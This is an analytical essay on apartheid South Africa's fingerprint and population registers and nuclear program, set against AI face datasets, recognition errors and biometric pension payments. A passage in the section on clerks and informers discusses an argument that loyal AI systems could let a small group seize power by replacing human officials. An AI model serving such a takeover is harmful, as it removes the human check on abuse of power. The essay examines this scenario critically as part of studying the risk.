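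Written records could have settled the matter, but the police destroyed most of theirs around 1992, including computer files on individuals, when it became clear that democracy was coming. In 1998 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, located eleven data tapes at police headquarters, but the tapes then disappeared. When an independent archive asked about them in 2006, the police said they could not find the tapes but had given printouts to the National Archives. The printouts were still missing when Edwards and Hecht published their article. Edwards also asked the police directly for records from before 1990. The one administrator who responded laughed and told him he would never get them.

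The lack of documents showing that computers helped the police hunt activists means little, because the police destroyed the files most likely to show it. The destruction confirms that computer files on individuals existed, but not how often anyone used them, since an outdated file on a dissident may have embarrassed the police as much as a useful one.

The other half of Edwards and Hecht's article covers South Africa's nuclear program, where activists also had to work from fragments but were right in their central suspicion. The government presented uranium enrichment as the next achievement of South African mining, and in 1970 Prime Minister Vorster announced a "unique" process for peaceful use. Five years later, members of the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement, stole files from the South African embassy in Bonn. The ANC argued that the process came from West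 Germany and was meant for building a bomb. Much of its evidence was circumstantial. For example, the process used too much energy to make commercial sense, and the nuclear site employed no black workers, even as cleaners. The US government dismissed the idea of a South African bomb until August 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert and an American satellite confirmed it. South Africa did build atomic bombs. The activists were wrong about fingerprints, but the nuclear case is a reason not to dismiss their other suspicions about the computers. Those suspicions remain unresolved partly because satellites can't photograph database searches the way they can a test site.

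### Can anyone test whether the registers "worked" politically?

Edwards and Hecht's claim that the registers succeeded politically is harder to check than their claim of technical failure. They argue that a broken register strengthened apartheid by making the government look modern. Since a working register would also have strengthened apartheid, by helping the police, almost no evidence could count against their claim unless they specify whom the registers were supposed to impress.

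Foreign governments were not impressed for long. The United States covertly encouraged the homelands policy in the early 1960s but condemned it by 1970. Edwards and Hecht accept this and say the main audience was the white minority, along with some black people who stood to benefit. Their evidence about this audience comes largely from officials' statements, such as the Bewysburo's 1966 boast that it had the world's second largest fingerprint collection. These show what officials wanted people to think. Praise for the registers from white voters, in opinion polls, letters or election speeches, would be better evidence that anyone believed it.

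Some of the evidence weighs against the claim that the registers served the regime as a display of modern administration. Six years after the Book of Life project began taking applications, nearly half of the 7.5 million people it was meant for still had no book. When the government announced in 1981 that it would fingerprint everyone, newspapers objected and at least one predicted a fiasco. According to Breckenridge, the threat of terrorism was the argument that won over the government's supporters. The government also became secretive about its computers, which would have limited how many people such a display could persuade. By the early 1980s it no longer disclosed how many mainframes it used for basic administration, and the annual reports of the police and the department in charge of black affairs had shrunk to a few pages.

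The claim is stronger if it is about the registers' legal effects, which did not depend on impressing anyone. The government of KwaZulu, a homeland that refused formal independence, had issued nearly 1.5 million certificates of citizenship by the end of 1978. Large amounts of pension money came with the certificates, whether or not anyone considered KwaZulu a country. This version of the claim is also easier to test, because historians can compare what officials achieved with and without computers. The comparison does not favor the computers, because green identity cards had already fixed the official race of most white, coloured and Indian adults before IBM's machines arrived.

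## What the registers suggest about AI that classifies and tracks people

By the late 1960s nearly every adult in South Africa had an official race, and comparisons with AI have often started from this classification. *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen on the image collections used to train computer vision, compares apartheid's racial categories with the labels in the UTKFace photograph set. It cites Edwards and Hecht on South Africa.

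### Racial labels in a training set

A group at the University of Tennessee at Knoxville built UTKFace from more than 20,000 photographs of faces. Each is labeled with an estimated age, a gender coded as zero or one, and a race coded from zero to four, for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Developers who train a program to predict race from these photographs use the codes as the correct answers. They adjust the program until its predictions agree with the codes, and can then run it on new faces.

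Like the population register, UTKFace records an impression of someone's face as a number, with no indication that anyone might have disagreed. Both also have a category for the people left over. The 1950 Act counted as coloured anyone who was neither white nor native, and UTKFace has "Others".

Crawford and Paglen found cruder judgments in ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that became a standard test for computer vision. Its 2,833 categories of person included "loser" and "kleptomaniac", and paid online workers sorted the pictures at an average of 50 a minute. Like the apartheid officials who classified people by their earlobes, these workers had little evidence to go on.

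The essay's history of South Africa needs correcting in two places. Crawford and Paglen describe the Book of Life as a unified passbook linked to an IBM database, but the register for black South Africans was separate and held on ICL machines. They also write that the classifications were based on appearance and general acceptance, but descent had replaced that test by the time IBM's computers arrived.

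The descent rule is the closest parallel to machine learning, because it derived a child's classification from those of the parents without anyone having to look at the child. A trained program also derives new labels from old ones, but a single error matters less. If an enumerator misjudged a man in 1951, his children could inherit the mistake, whereas one wrong label among 20,000 photographs hardly affects a program. A prejudice that most of the labelers shared would survive, because the program would learn it as a pattern in the data.

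The biggest difference is legal. A race code in UTKFace is attached to a photograph, without a name or identity number, and no law relies on it as the Group Areas Act relied on the population register. A program trained on UTKFace could have similar consequences if, say, a police force used it to search camera footage for people of one race, or a government recorded its classifications in identity files. The harm would depend on the decision to use the program that way at least as much as on the dataset.

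Sorting faces also has uses that are easy to miss in a comparison with apartheid. Critics showed that IBM's facial-recognition software often failed on people with darker skin, which would have been hard to show without sorting test faces by skin tone. IBM responded with Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million Flickr photographs with measurements of skull shape and facial symmetry. Crawford and Paglen object that this "simply serves to improve the efficiency of surveillance systems".

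Whether people gain from better recognition depends on what happens to them once they are identified. A person whom recognition software fails to identify may be unable to collect a pension. But Black South Africans who obtained a second passbook under a new number benefited from the Bewysburo's failure to recognize them.

### Could AI have cleared the backlog?

At its 1955 pace, the Bewysburo would have needed more than thirty years to classify its ten million sets of fingerprints. By the end of the 1980s, Breckenridge reports, the fingerprint section at Home Affairs classified 1.5 million new sets in a single year, a pace that would have finished the Bewysburo's job in under seven years. The department had looked for an automated system without success, so it apparently did this by hand. If each clerk classified thirty sets a day, the limit an official had given in 1952, the work needed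 about 200 full-time clerks. A government willing to pay for them could speed up the work considerably without computers.

The South African state did not get an accurate register. In the late 1990s, Home Affairs held forty million fingerprints, with an estimated four to five million duplicate sets.

To find every duplicate among ten million sets, a program that compares each set with every other has to check about 50 trillion pairs. If it wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would report 50 million false duplicates, and someone would have to check them. At an error rate of one in a billion, it would report 50,000, which seven clerks could check in a year if each checked thirty a day. The program also has to become more accurate as the register grows, because doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

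Such accuracy is much easier to reach with ten carefully taken prints from each person than with one smudged print, a difference that government officials do not always mention. In 2007 the US secretary of homeland security, Michael Chertoff, said his department would soon be able to check visitors' fingerprints against prints collected "in battlefields and safehouses all around the world". His example was a man whom an alert officer had turned away at Chicago's O'Hare airport. A couple of years later, parts of the man's prints were found on the steering wheel of a truck bomb in Iraq. In this story, the fingerprints showed only afterwards that the officer had made the right decision.

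Breckenridge thinks Chertoff greatly exaggerated. Months earlier, the government's standards institute had noted that even the most carefully compiled ten-finger systems needed a human expert to complete a match. Heavy federal spending over the next five years made it possible to compare full sets of fingerprints across FBI, immigration and military databases. But when Breckenridge published his book in 2014, experts still did almost all the important work on single prints like those found on a bomb.

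Fingerprint matches can be badly wrong. In 2004 US authorities arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in a terrorism case because they mistook a fingerprint found in Madrid for his. The FBI had his prints on file only because he had served in the military. A larger database makes this kind of error more likely, since it will contain more people whose prints resemble the one at the scene.

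Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since 2014, and a government could probably now clear the Bewysburo's backlog with a small staff. The register's stale addresses would be harder to fix. Pretoria received movement records on forms, and the people they described often had good reason to hide where they lived. Software could have read those forms sooner, but it could not have corrected false information on them.

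Modern governments can collect data about people without relying on forms. A camera can record a face without the person's cooperation, while the Bewysburo needed an identity number or a set of inked prints. Phones and electronic payments create records whenever someone uses them. Such data would probably have helped the police more than a faster way of classifying fingerprints.

### Clerks, informers and homeland leaders

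Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group seize power with little human support. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but loyal AI systems could replace them. The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to watch its own population.

Apartheid needed many people, from census enumerators to police. The evidence that staff shortages slowed the registers is much stronger than the evidence that refusals did. Most of the fingerprint trainees the Bewysburo hired in 1954 left, but Breckenridge describes the work as intolerable and badly paid, and nothing suggests that the trainees objected to the pass laws. Some police were reluctant to demand passbooks in 1960, yet arrests soon rose. The clearest refusal was the strike by ICL's employees in Britain. So AI would have saved the government a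 great deal of labor, but it is less clear that it would have removed a moral check.

The police relied on informers, who could report what people were planning. No population register contained that information. AI could do some of the informers' work today if the police had access to private messages, but it would have learned very little about an underground movement from the names, addresses and tax payments in the black population register alone.

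The homelands fit the argument better. If Breckenridge is right that Verwoerd turned to homeland governments because his central register had failed, the failure made Pretoria depend on black leaders whom it did not fully control. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the chief minister of KwaZulu, was good at exploiting this dependence. He refused formal independence but accepted money and administrative powers that strengthened his position. After KwaZulu became self-governing in 1977, Pretoria gave it control over old-age pensions. In 1979 Pretoria gave it a budget of more than 204 million rand, about a third of it for health and welfare.

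With a working register, the government might have needed Buthelezi less and given him less in return for his cooperation. It would still have wanted homelands, because it was using them to take away black people's citizenship.

### Arrests that need no accurate file

Police could enforce the pass laws without accurate records in Pretoria, and face-matching software could similarly be useful to police even if it were often wrong. If officers may stop anyone the software flags, each alert gives them a reason for a stop, and errors have few consequences for them unless a court or a supervisor keeps count. Mayfield's case shows that a false match can be enough for an arrest even when experts have examined it.

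The comparison is limited because the pass laws already let police stop any black person at will, so unreliable software would have added little to their power. Such software matters more in a country where police have to justify a stop, because they can cite an alert as the reason.

If a system can do harm without being accurate, its critics don't need to exaggerate what it can do. Anti-apartheid activists did exaggerate, and Edwards and Hecht write that the activists took the state's fantasies at face value. Breckenridge similarly says that most historians believed the government's public claims and "massively overstated" its powers of surveillance. Critics of AI make the same mistake when they treat a minister's speech or a company's brochure as evidence of what a system does.

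Crawford and Paglen mostly avoid this error, because their main complaint is that the labels are unreliable. The age and gender labels in IBM's dataset came from three online workers' guesses about each photograph, which they compare to a carnival game of guessing people's weight. A program can be bad at this sort of guessing and still be good at recognizing the same face in two photographs, so how well it does one is a poor guide to how well it does the other.

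Edwards and Hecht think that activists' exaggerated scenarios substantially influenced international opinion and government policy, which is partly why exaggeration is tempting. But it can also do harm, because people who believe a register is infallible may not try to evade it in the way that people with several passbooks did.

Some of the activists' claims were also wrong mainly about timing. The police raid they imagined on Victoria Street was not possible in 1982, but Edwards and Hecht accepted in 2010 that such instant searches may have become easy. Someone who described the same raid today could well be right, but would still need evidence that a particular police force had the necessary data and could search it.

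### From passbooks to pensions

In *Biometric State*, Breckenridge argues that most of the authoritarian effects of universal, centralized fingerprinting will persist under automation "unless we pay special attention to them". He finds some support for this in the United States and Europe, where the largest centralized systems cover people with fewer rights, such as criminal suspects, immigrants and welfare recipients. Engineers have opposed proposals to register every citizen there, as have politicians on the left and the right. He also writes that automated fingerprinting has been an important part of the growth of American imprisonment, but he offers little evidence for how much it contributed.

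His book also contains the best counterexample, which began with KwaZulu's pensions. In 1980 an official of the Black Sash, an organization of liberal women who used the law against apartheid, described a pay point where old people had waited three days. The officer in charge stayed for three hours and shouted at them. The KwaZulu government had been saving money by withholding payments, and the Black Sash helped pensioners challenge this in court. In 1983 the homeland's auditor-general told its legislature that pensioners were "unfortunately" now aware of their rights.

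KwaZulu later hired First National Bank to make the payments. The bank's contractor first tried to identify pensioners by voice, partly because fingerprinting reminded people of the passbook. In early tests the system was 96 percent accurate and seemed to fail only when people were drunk or under acute stress, but it became unreliable in larger trials. The contractor switched to fingerprints, which worked. According to the bank, pensioners soon got over their fear of fingerprinting because they had nothing else to live on.

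By 1995 the system was paying 320,000 people. In 1998 the democratic government introduced a grant for poor children and delivered it with similar technology. About fifteen years later, eighteen million people, a third of the population, were receiving monthly grants of some kind.

This shows that fingerprinting a population can help it, but it only partly answers Breckenridge's warning, which is about universal central registers. The pension machines' task was easier than the Bewysburo's. A pensioner stated who she was, and the machine compared her finger with the print on record for that person. The police wanted to find an unknown man's name from his print. Pensioners also wanted the machine to recognize them, whereas people whose passbooks counted against them hoped the Bewysburo would fail to identify them.

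Pension payments ran on a system separate from the population register. After apartheid, Home Affairs planned a single smart card that would connect the register with banking, health care, vehicle licences and the courts. Cash Paymaster Services, the company that First National Bank had set up to pay pensions, refused to take part. After a decade of confusion, Home Affairs reduced its project to a plain identity card.

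Keeping the systems apart made it harder for one department to see everything about a person, but it gave a private company a great deal of power over poor people's income. The company and its competitors justified their prices by promising to stop fraud, which did occur. Officials in the former Ciskei homeland, for example, had used their toes and other body parts to fake the fingerprints on false pension claims.

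The new contracts brought new corruption, and a former welfare minister went to prison in 1996. Payment firms generally kept about 10 percent of the grant budget, and by 2012 the fees on the national contract came to more than 10 billion rand. Breckenridge expected lenders to eventually gain the most influence from such systems, because each payment adds to a financial record of someone who may never have had a bank account.
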